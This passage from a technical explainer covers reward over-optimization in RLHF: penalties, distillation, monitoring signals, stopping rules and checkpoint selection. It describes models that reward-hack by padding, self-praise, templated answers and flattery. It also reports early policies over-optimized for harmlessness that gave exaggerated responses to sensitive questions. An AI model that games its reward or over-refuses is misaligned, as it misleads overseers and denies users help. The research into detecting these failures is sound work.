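| | Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
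| | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| | Reward model with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| | Reward model with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty raised the peak and greatly reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, which shows how misleading this reward model was.

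Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the response the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and missing the required answer format, while the penalty favored a short, correct one in the usual format. The penalty could also count against an excellent but unusual answer, which tests with a single correct answer would rarely show. This could matter more for a chat assistant.

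The penalty's strength didn't need precise tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 stayed between 79.8% and 81.0% when the penalty made up 60% or more of the combined score, but fell to 72.5% when it made up 20%. Larger predictors matched the reward model's representation more accurately but were worse for selecting responses, because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well.

### Training a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers

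Distillation avoids drawing n responses for every request. The team runs best-of-n on many prompts and trains the model to produce the winning kind of answer in one attempt. What the model imitates determines whether it keeps the tolerance that a moderate n provides.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) showed that best-of-n gives the same distribution as fully converged reinforcement learning with a particular reward and KL penalty. The reward is the logarithm of a response's percentile under the reference model. When repeated responses are rare, the penalty's coefficient is 1/(n − 1), or about 0.07 for n = 16. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 99th raises the reward by 0.68, but moving from the 99th to the very top adds only 0.01. Because the reward depends only on rank, raising a response's score without changing its rank has no effect.

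A model trained to imitate best-of-n sampling from the original reference model, with n fixed, has a definite stopping point, because further training should change little once the model matches that distribution. In Sessa and colleagues' summarization experiments with n = 4, 8 and 16, the reward did level off, and it did so earlier for smaller n. Training too long should then do little harm, provided n itself isn't past the point where quality peaks. But the experiments measured proxy reward, so they don't show directly that quality held steady.

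*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of training a model to imitate best-of-n can make it only as good as best-of-n from the starting model. Sessa and colleagues therefore repeat the process, each time using best-of-n from a recent version of the model. Each round multiplies the effective n by n, so with n = 2, three rounds are equivalent to best-of-8 from the original model, and ten rounds to best-of-1,024.

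Repeating the process removes the tolerance for overshooting that a moderate n provides. Each round takes about the same amount of compute, so rising compute use no longer discourages a team from going too far. In the first section's example of unfamiliar responses, quality is close to its peak after three rounds. Doubling the rounds to six raises the effective n to 64 and loses about 93% of the gain, whereas doubling n from its best value of 10 loses 13%.

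Sessa and colleagues present this continuous movement as an advantage because nobody has to choose a penalty strength in advance. Google DeepMind used J-BOND, the practical version of the method, to train the Gemma 1.1 models. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the KL divergence grew steadily while the proxy reward kept rising. A team using this method therefore needs a stopping rule, as it would with ordinary reinforcement learning.

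The training loss matters too. The voice system's model was trained with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates from sampled alternatives to its worst responses. This also teaches the model to prefer its own best answers, but DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses in each pair and doesn't stop at the best-of-n distribution.

After distillation, a team can no longer undo the optimization by lowering n. It can instead go back to an earlier checkpoint, if it saved one from each round, or mix the trained weights with the reference model's.

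A team can also keep best-of-n and train the model to supply better candidates for it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes this approach. The model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and it explores more as n grows. The team can still change n, but the model has adapted to one value. If the team later lowers n to 1, users will sometimes get an exploratory response.

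## What to measure during a run without the true reward

Most training methods can still take a policy past its peak, so a team has to watch for signs of over-optimization during the run. The training program already records some of these signs, but they mostly show that the policy has changed. Signs that require a second model or paid labelers come closer to showing whether it has improved.

### Free signals from the training log

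The proxy reward doesn't show when the true reward peaks, because training raises the proxy both before and after that point. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, and had three stronger models grade its answers every 25 steps. In all four runs, the training reward was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before it. In the two runs with a weak training judge, the stronger models' scores peaked around the middle of training.

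A flat loss is equally uninformative. Standard GRPO compares each response with the others for the same prompt, so the advantages always sum to zero. The loss at the start of each update is therefore zero apart from any KL penalty, whether the policy has improved or worsened. Offline losses fall during training, but in the DPO experiments described earlier they had little relation to the win rate.

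KL divergence measures how far a run has moved from its starting model. Researchers have compared this distance with the KL at which the gold reward peaked in gold-model experiments, but that KL changes with the reward model, the data and the algorithm. KL divergence also doesn't show whether the model's changes are useful or exploit the reward model.

Response length can reveal padding. Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses grew much longer during training and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. A fall in length can also be a warning, as in the earlier experiment where rewarding factual accuracy produced short, vague summaries. But some answers get longer because they improve, so we can't locate the peak from length alone.

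Entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are. Yang and colleagues saw responses collapse into low-entropy templates late in their ordinary rubric runs. But entropy also falls in healthy runs, as the policy stops writing its worst answers. It can also stay the same through the peak and the decline that follows, as in the length example from the first section, where training shifts the whole distribution of lengths without narrowing it.

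Counting phrases that recur across unrelated prompts can catch other exploits. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al.) describes early policies that gave the same exaggerated response to all remotely sensitive questions and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Splitting the reward by type of prompt helped explain this behavior. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the policy's scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On ordinary requests for help, its scores were still in the normal range. A single average would have hidden this difference. The team concluded that the policy was over-optimized for harmlessness and probably still under-optimized for helpfulness. The comparison needs no new data because a team already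 has both sets of scores, but it only shows where the reward model is extrapolating, not whether it is wrong.

Rubric-based training allows one more check without an outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, then compute how probable it would find the same answers without the rubric. They call the difference the self-internalization gap:

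gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write by default what it would write with the rubric. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the stronger judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of their peak.

A hundred steps can matter, since the medical run with the weak judge peaked on an outside benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The gap also misses problems that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with a strong training judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model.

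### A reward model kept out of training

Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves, much like the training and test sets of supervised learning, and trained separate reward models on each. They optimized policies against the models from one half only and used the models from the other half to score the policies throughout training. The two sets of scores agreed closely at first, but later the held-out models gave lower scores.

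The scores diverge because the policy learns to exploit errors specific to the training model. Comparing the scores does not reveal errors that both models share, such as a bias toward long answers.

Suppose response quality has variance 1, an error shared by the training and held-out reward models has variance 0.5, and each model's own error also has variance 0.5, all independent and normally distributed. When optimization has raised the training model's score by 2, quality has risen by 1, the shared error by 0.5 and the training model's own error by 0.5. The held-out model's score has risen by 1.5, so the gap between the scores is 0.5, only half of the total error.

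Quality is still rising in this example, so the gap can grow before the policy peaks. A fall in the held-out score is a stronger warning, but the score may never fall if both models share the error that matters most.

The two reward models can share errors because the same people labeled both halves, the same models generated the responses, or both reward models started from the same pretrained model. Bai and colleagues warn that these shared errors make their test inconclusive. The larger reward model in the earlier ensemble experiments had the same weakness.

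Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a held-out set of several thousand samples to give the two scores a common zero point. They also found that larger held-out models distinguished better between policies.

Splitting the data leaves fewer comparisons for the training reward model, but this may reduce the attainable gain only slightly. Aouad and colleagues propose that the gain grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If so, cutting 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the gain by about 3%. Each half still needs well over 2,000 comparisons.

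*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) made a similar comparison using best-of-n, with reward models trained on separate sets of 10,000 examples. Even at n = 256, two models built on features extracted by a language model agreed with each other much better than two standard reward models did. They were therefore less sensitive to the choice of training data, but they could still share any error in those features. Neither experiment compared the held-out score with a known peak.

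### Outliers inside a compressed reward model

Exploitation may also be visible in a reward model's internal representation of a response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training keeps information that helps predict people's choices and penalizes the rest, a method called an information bottleneck. In this compressed representation, responses that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the supervised model's responses.

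They calculate an outlier score in four steps:

1. Run the supervised model's responses through InfoRM, and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting vectors.
2. For each policy response, with vector s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This measures distance relative to how much the supervised model's responses vary in each direction.
3. Use the chi-squared distribution to find p, the chance that an ordinary response would lie at least that far from the mean.
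4. Report the share of policy responses with p below 0.01.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that is 2 units from the mean in the first direction has d² = 4 and p = 14%, so it isn't an outlier. A response only 0.5 units away in the second direction has d² = 25 and a p of about four in a million, so it is one.

If the vectors are normally distributed, about 1% of the supervised model's own responses will count as outliers. Real vectors are only roughly normal, so a team should measure this baseline on supervised responses it didn't use to compute μ and Σ.

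In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the outlier share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as exploitation appeared. GPT-4 identified the exploited responses using a checklist of repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance. The checklist didn't include other exploits, such as flattery or confident false claims.

Miao and colleagues also used the outlier share to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model. On two sets of prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to both the one from the full run and one trained with a tuned KL penalty. They chart the gains but don't discuss their size. The comparison shows that stopping early was better than continuing, but without a gold reward it can't show how close the stopping point was to the peak.

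The method requires a reward model with a bottleneck, because outliers in a standard reward model's representation didn't reliably correspond to exploits. It also measures difference from the supervised model, so it might flag a new and better kind of answer.

### Language-model judges

A language model not used in training can grade a sample of responses at each checkpoint. Yang and colleagues ran a stronger judge every 20 steps. It cost 20 times as much per input token as the training judge, which made it too expensive to grade every training response. It also came from a different developer, which makes shared errors less likely.

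They argue that a fixed bias in this judge would shift its whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so it couldn't explain a rise and fall. But they acknowledge that errors that vary with the policy could change the shape. Biases toward length and style are errors of this kind, because their effect grows as the policy adopts the style.

Suppose the judge in the length example adds half a point for each standard deviation of extra length. Its score then peaks when average length has risen by 3 standard deviations instead of 2, and stopping there loses 25% of the gain. If the judge adds a full point, its score peaks at 4 standard deviations, and stopping there loses the whole gain.

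In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a case where a judge-based benchmark did not reveal the damage from reward hacking. They trained one model with a bonus for praising its own answers and another without it. On a strict test of instruction following, the self-praising model scored 23.7 and the other 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. They suspect that some exploits happen to match the Arena-Hard judge's preferences.

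The judge's instructions matter as well. Mahmoud and colleagues asked judges to rate answers on seven-point scales without a rubric. The medical model trained with the strong judge had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so a judge using them could easily miss these losses. A team that trains on rubrics should therefore also ask a judge for an overall verdict without a rubric.

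A panel of judges can also show how much of the policy's recent progress is real. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three stronger judges rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak training judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The measure requires running three expensive judges at every checkpoint.

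### Searching the log for an exploit

Language models can also search a training log for habits that have spread. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works by giving the training judge a known bias. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and medical questions, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

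They defined the onset of exploitation as the first step that met both of these conditions, after smoothing:

- **Reward gap:** the average reward exceeded the average score without the bonus by at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
- **Shortcut prevalence:** at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the highest-scoring responses contained the feature.

A reward gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earned the bonus. Wang and colleagues tried all 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference onset, and reported the earliest and latest as a range. Reference onsets fell between steps 68 and 478. The range was 4 steps wide in one run and 142 in another, where the policy adopted the rewarded format gradually.

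Exploitation began earlier when the feature was correlated with good answers at the start of training. Such exploits are probably also harder to notice, because at first they become more common alongside real improvements.

The detectors did not see the score without the bonus. Wang and colleagues' own detector is an agent that compares early and late checkpoints, looks for a suspicious habit, counts how often it occurs and then narrows down when it began. They compared it with general coding agents and with simple monitors that read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed checkpoints:

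| Detector | Onsets found | Average error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, two versions | 6 of 6 | 20 and 28 |
| General coding agents, four versions | 6 of 6 | 33 to 70 |
| Fixed monitors, two versions | 3 of 6 | 72 and 100, for the onsets found |

The better version of the specialized agent cost about 5 cents in computation per log. Detecting an exploit during a live run would be harder, because the agent read completed logs and could work backward from late checkpoints where the exploit was obvious. All six logs contained an exploit, so the test doesn't show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

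Finding the reference onset also requires a clean reward (the judge's score without the bonus) and knowing which feature earns the bonus. A team whose judge has unknown biases has neither, so it can't use this definition on its own run. The onset isn't necessarily the peak in quality, because the definition allows quality to still be rising.

### Small batches of human comparisons

Human comparisons of checkpoints come closest to measuring the true reward, but they are slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two versions of a model at once and choose the better reply at each turn. The models improved during training, but by much less than the reward model had predicted.

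Much of the difference arose because the prediction used single replies to conversations that other models had written, while in the human test the two versions wrote every reply. The reward model's scores were less optimistic on the conversations from the human test. Human checks should therefore resemble real use as closely as possible.

The same labels can also test the reward model on the policy's current responses. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with people on 74% of test pairs from their base dataset but only 67% of those from models trained with RLHF. A fall like this means the reward has become a less reliable guide, though it can also happen because the responses are closer in quality.

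With only 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to show that a policy has slipped from 60% to 57%. A team can learn more about possible exploits by having people read the responses on which the training reward and a held-out model disagree most, but it still needs a random sample to estimate average quality.

People can miss exploits too, especially if they share the original labelers' taste for long or flattering answers. It helps to include a few experts with time to check facts.

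### When a signal becomes a target

A team that repeatedly uses a signal to choose checkpoints or settings is also optimizing that signal. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and a team measures each one's win rate on a separate batch of 100 comparisons. The highest measured win rate will be nearly 8 points too high on average, by chance alone. More comparisons reduce this error, but they don't remove any bias in the judge. A team that tries 30 settings and keeps the one a judge likes best will tend to select whatever style the judge prefers.

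The pressure is much stronger if the signal becomes part of the reward. Miao and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty on Mahalanobis distance, and the outlier share stayed low. The penalty directly reduces the distances used to compute that share, so a low share is no longer independent evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward. GPT-4's comparisons also favored the penalty, and they are better evidence.

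Some signals may stay accurate even after they are used in training. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) used monitors of a model's internal states to shape its training reward. After training, the monitors still caught nearly all the exploits in a fixed set of 553 labeled responses, with few false alarms. But a fixed set can't show whether the monitors would catch new exploits that the policy develops to avoid them.

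A team should therefore reserve at least one signal, use it for no decisions until the end of the run, and then apply it to fresh prompts.

| Signal | Cost | Main blind spots | Comparison with a known peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward and loss | Free | Can look the same before and after the peak | Reward was highest at or near the end of every rubric run |
| KL divergence | Free | Which changes are exploits | Tested with gold models, but the peak varies between setups |
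| Length, entropy and repetition | Free | Exploits that leave them unchanged | None |
| Self-internalization gap | Extra sampling | Anything the rubric leaves out | Within 100 steps of a judge panel's peak |
| Held-out reward model | Some of the comparisons and a second model | Errors from shared data, labelers or base model | None |
| Outlier share | A reward model with a bottleneck | Exploits that resemble ordinary responses | None, though stopping by it beat a KL penalty |
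| Language-model judge | Fees at every checkpoint | Length and style biases, and gaps in its instructions | Usually serves as the reference itself |
| Agent that reads the log | About 5 cents per log in one study | Exploits that are still rare; false alarms not measured | Tested on known onsets, not peaks |
| Human comparisons | Highest | Small changes and biases that people share | Closest available measure of the true reward |

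## Turning noisy measurements into a decision to stop

A team has to use noisy comparisons of checkpoints to decide when to end the run and which checkpoint to keep. If the team has saved earlier checkpoints, ending the run late only wastes computation, whereas keeping a late checkpoint loses quality. It therefore makes sense to be patient about ending the run and cautious about which checkpoint to keep.

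### How many comparisons it takes

AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark used for several earlier results, has 805 prompts. If a checkpoint wins half of its comparisons with the reference model, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 805), or about 1.8 percentage points. The true win rate could easily be 3 points higher or lower.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ between two models. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

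n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt. For two checkpoints near 50%, tested on separate prompts, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Detecting a difference of 2 points then takes about 9,800 prompts for each checkpoint.

Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts reduces V, because some prompts are easy for both and some are hard for both. If their scores have correlation ρ, V falls to 0.5 · (1 − ρ). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V is usually close to the variance of one model's score, here 0.25. Pairing therefore roughly halves the number of prompts needed. Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the saving could differ for win rates.

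Some of the remaining noise comes from the model answering the same prompt differently each time. When Wang compared two training runs on a programming benchmark, this randomness contributed a standard error about six times as large as the choice of questions did. If win rates behave similarly, sampling four responses per prompt from each checkpoint cuts the number of prompts needed to about 1,300. It doesn't reduce the number of judgments, so it helps only when prompts are scarce.

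A judge can also compare the two checkpoints' responses directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one checkpoint beats the reference model 52% of the time and the other 50%, the first beats the second 52% of the time. This takes only one judgment per prompt:

| Design for detecting a 2-point difference | Prompts | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each checkpoint | 19,600 | 19,600 |
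| Same prompts, each checkpoint against the reference | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| Same, with four responses per checkpoint | 1,300 | 10,600 |
| The two checkpoints against each other | 4,900 | 4,900 |

These numbers assume that the prompts are unrelated. Several turns of one conversation, or several versions of one question, carry less information than the same number of separate prompts. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for this grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. A simple check is to compare two sets of responses from the same checkpoint, since any difference between them must be noise.

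Lowering the sampling temperature makes responses less random, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior the team is trying to measure and can increase the noise from the choice of questions.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

As in the previous section's example, the best-scoring of several equally good checkpoints looks better than it is. With 20 such checkpoints, 805 prompts for each and independent errors, the highest win rate will be about 3.3 points too high on average. If every checkpoint is scored on the same prompts, they share part of the error. With a correlation of 0.5, the average overestimate falls to about 2.3 points, which is still larger than many real differences between neighboring checkpoints.

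Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 training runs on mathematics and commonsense questions. They used half of the test questions to choose the most accurate checkpoint. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

Larger validation sets improved the choice, but still gave no clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint. In 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing by accuracy on about 300 separate problems gained 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Choosing by validation loss was worse than keeping the last checkpoint. Keeping the last checkpoint may still be risky in preference training, where quality can fall much further after the peak.

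Testing many pairs of checkpoints also produces false alarms. In *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of nine models and corrected for the 36 possible pairs. After this correction, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

Averaging the scores of neighboring checkpoints reduces noise without new prompts. When Wang compared two training runs, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging the scores of five consecutive checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, also found that averaging helped in pretraining, where the last 30 checkpoints of a model could differ by 1.7 points on a science test. If quality follows a parabola, averaging equally spaced neighbors lowers every score by the same amount,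 so the peak stays at the same checkpoint.

A smooth curve can still be misleading if a team uses the same prompts at every checkpoint, because an unusual set of prompts can distort the whole curve. The team therefore needs fresh prompts to measure the quality of the checkpoint it chooses.

### Rules for ending a run

Stopping after a fixed number of steps is the simplest rule, but it can't adapt to the run. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. They also predicted the 20th percentile of onset, the step by which one run in five has started hacking. An early percentile like this is a safer step limit than the median, which comes too late for half of all runs.

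A KL limit adapts to how fast the policy moves, and a team can measure KL more precisely than quality. However, setting the limit requires using earlier runs to estimate the KL at which quality peaks.

Patience rules use quality measurements from the run itself. One version stops after k declines in a row. According to JuliaHub's documentation for an early-stopping package, this rule comes from a 1998 chapter by Lutz Prechelt, who applied it to rising loss. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes another version, which stops after k evaluations without an improvement.

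The two versions respond very differently to noise. If quality is flat and the errors are independent, every order of k + 1 scores is equally likely, so the chance of k declines in a row is 1/(k + 1)!, which is 1 in 6 for k = 2 and 1 in 24 for k = 3. But after four evaluations, the chance that the next two both fail to beat the best score so far is 4 in 6.

A patience rule is more likely to stop a run by accident when evaluations are frequent. Over eight evaluations of a flat curve, the chance of two declines in a row is 67%, and the chance of three in a row is 17%. Stopping on a flat curve does no harm, but the same noise can end a run that is improving slowly. The chance that the next two scores both decline rises from 1 in 6 when errors are independent to 1 in 4 when they drift from one checkpoint to the next like a random walk.

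The last option is to train for a generous number of steps and then choose among all the checkpoints. This avoids stopping too early, but it uses the most computation. It also compares the most checkpoints, which raises the risk of choosing one that scored best only because of noise.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the two-decline rule in *EvalStop* by simulating a computing cluster with 200 training jobs, 80% of them RLHF. In about 60% of the RLHF jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through the run and then fell. In the others, it rose throughout. The rule received a noisy evaluation score after every 15% of the run.

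The table compares three rules. The first stops after two declines and keeps the best checkpoint, the second stops when the training loss levels off, and the third stops every RLHF job at a fixed point. Precision is the share of stopped jobs that were over-optimizing, recall is the share of over-optimizing jobs that the rule stopped, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy jobs that it stopped.

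| Rule | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines | 98% | 99% | 1.5% |
| Loss plateau | 57% | 38% | 25% |
| Fixed stop | 57% | 100% | 65% |

The false-positive rates for the two-decline rule and the fixed stop understate how often they stopped healthy RLHF jobs. The fixed stop ended every RLHF job, healthy or not, so its false-positive rate among healthy RLHF jobs must be 100%. Its overall rate of 65% makes sense only if the healthy jobs include other kinds of training in the cluster. If so, the two-decline rule stopped a little over 2% of healthy RLHF jobs, which is still very few.

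These results come from a simulator with assumed curves, in which the evaluation score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. A judge that favors long answers would violate that central assumption. Zhang and colleagues did not test the rule on records of real training runs.

The simulated declines were also easy to see, with scores falling by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak. The rule did worse as the noise approached that size. When noise rose from 0.05 to 0.12, precision fell from 91% to 81% and recall from 89% to 70%. A fall from a 60% to a 57% win rate on 805 prompts is about 1.7 times the standard error, which is close to the ratio of decline to noise in the noisiest of these conditions.

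The best number of declines to wait for before stopping, k, depends on how often a team evaluates. When evaluations came every 15% of the run, few remained after the peak, so k = 4 stopped only 2 jobs, while k = 2 stopped 93. With k = 2, stopping early saved 24% of the planned computation when evaluations came every 5% of the run, 10% when they came every 15%, and less than 1% when they came every 30%.

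### A geometric rule that avoids decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that doesn't need quality measurements during the run. The rule applies to small decision problems, in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and chooses an action in each.

The rule describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function gives a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy and true rewards give two directions, separated by an angle.

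The policy starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction. Once the path is more than 90° from the direction of the true reward, the true reward falls.

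Suppose we know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain per unit of distance straight along the proxy's direction

For example, if θ is 30°, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its full rate, which happens when the path has turned more than 60° from the proxy. If it has turned 70°, the true reward could lie anywhere from 40° to 100° from the path. It might be rising at 77% of its full rate or falling at 17%, and the rule stops because it might be falling. (The inequality in the paper's pseudocode appears to be reversed, but the theorem has it the right way round.)

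Karwowski and colleagues proved that this rule prevents any decline if the bound on the angle is correct. In their experiments, optimizing the proxy without the rule eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of cases. With the rule, the true reward never declined, but between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss tended to be smaller when the two rewards were closer together.

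One objection is that the rule will stop too early to be useful. Suppose the proxy rewards a game character for moving right. Early in training, the character moves right but can't jump, so it falls into pits more often. If the rule had to allow for the possibility that falling into pits was the real goal, it would stop training before the character learned to jump. The bound on the angle excludes such absurd goals only if it is tight enough. The average losses from stopping early can be large even in problems where the researchers constructed both rewards.

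For language models, finding a useful bound on the angle is even harder. With one prompt and a complete response as the action, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over all possible responses, weighted equally. If this correlation were 0.6, the rule would stop training once the proxy's rate of gain fell below 80% of its maximum. But nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, so the correlation shows little about the fluent answers that matter.

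Replacing the distance in this rule with the square root of KL divergence doesn't work either. In the length example from the first section, the proxy reward rises linearly with that distance, so the rule would never end training.

### Choosing a checkpoint from training logs

A training log contains far more rewards than a team could collect by evaluating checkpoints separately. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, use it to choose checkpoints at almost no extra cost. For each checkpoint, they:

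1. Take the problems from the 100 training steps before it.
2. Rank them by the model's uncertainty, the average negative log-probability per token of its answers.
3. Average the reward on the most uncertain 3% to 10% or so, and keep the checkpoint with the highest average.

The idea is that success on hard problems distinguishes checkpoints better than success on easy ones. The tests used three models with up to 1 billion parameters, each trained separately on three sets of mathematics problems and evaluated on four benchmarks. For the three training sets, the method chose the best checkpoint, or tied for best, in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 2, 2 and 3 for keeping the last checkpoint.

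This evidence is weak. The percentage of problems was chosen using MATH-500, which was also one of the four benchmarks. Some of the largest gains were on a set of 50 competition problems, where a 5-point gain means only two or three more problems solved. The selection score is also noisy, since 100 steps of 8 problems each give 800 problems, and 3% of those is only 24.

The method also requires a reward based on checking the answers. A learned reward model may be least reliable on the prompts where the policy is most uncertain, so a high average could mean that the policy has found an exploit. In preference training, the log can help you decide which checkpoints to examine, but it can't show which is best.

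### A worked decision

Suppose pilot runs gave a first budget of 3.2 nats, as in the earlier example, and the policy reaches it at step 300. The team continues to step 800 and saves eight checkpoints. A judge compares each with the reference model on the same 805 prompts. These are invented results:

| Step | KL (nats) | Win rate (%) | Average with both neighbors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 55.3 | |
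| 200 | 1.4 | 57.9 | 57.7 |
| 300 | 3.2 | 59.9 | 58.9 |
| 400 | 5.8 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| 500 | 9.0 | 61.1 | 59.5 |
| 600 | 13.0 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| 700 | 17.6 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| 800 | 23.0 | 55.2 | |

The KL limit ends training at step 300. Stopping after one decline ends it at step 400 and keeps checkpoint 300, even though the score fell by only half a standard error. Stopping after two declines ends it at step 700 and keeps checkpoint 500, which has the highest score overall. Averaging each score with its neighbors puts checkpoint 400 first.

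Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for the difference between two of these win rates. Checkpoint 500 scores 5.9 points higher than checkpoint 800, or 3.4 standard errors. That exceeds the threshold of about 3.1 for significance after correcting for all 28 pairs, so quality as measured by this judge has almost certainly fallen by the end. Checkpoint 500 scores only 1.2 points higher than checkpoint 300, which could easily be noise.

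The team can therefore rule out the last checkpoint, but not choose between 300, 400 and 500 by score alone. Suppose it considers the peak equally likely to be at any of the three. If distance from the reference model grows in proportion to the number of steps, the reinforcement learning formula gives the share of the peak gain that each choice would lose:

| Checkpoint kept | Peak at 300 | Peak at 400 | Peak at 500 | Average loss |
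|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| 400 | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 500 | 18% | 3% | 0% | 7% |

Checkpoint 400 is the best choice, even though its score is the lowest of the three. Checkpoint 500 has the highest score but the largest expected loss, because keeping a checkpoint that is too late is about twice as bad here as keeping one that is too early.

A known bias in the judge can change the decision. If the judge overrates long answers and the policy's answers are getting longer, the true peak probably comes earlier than the peak in the scores. Suppose the team then estimates a 50% chance that the true peak is at step 300, 30% for step 400 and 20% for step 500. Checkpoints 300 and 400 both have an expected loss of about 3%, but checkpoint 300 is safer because it has had less training against the proxy.

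The invented scores come from a curve that peaks at step 400 with a win rate of 60.0%, plus random noise. The true win rate of checkpoint 500 is 59.7%, so its measured score was 1.4 points too high. Another 805 fresh prompts would be enough to confirm that checkpoint 400 beats the reference model. Showing that it beats either neighboring checkpoint, a difference of about 0.3 points, would take more than 200,000 prompts.

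## Training on the model's own judgments, with no outside labels

Some training methods use no human labels and no separate reward model. The model answers each question several times, and its reward depends only on how well the answers agree or how confident it was in them. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on mathematics, where they can check the answers and see when the reward diverges from accuracy.

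### Votes and certainty as rewards

In majority voting, the program samples perhaps eight responses to a problem and treats the most common final answer as correct. Responses with that answer receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. Certainty rewards instead use the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. One version multiplies these probabilities, and another rewards low average entropy.

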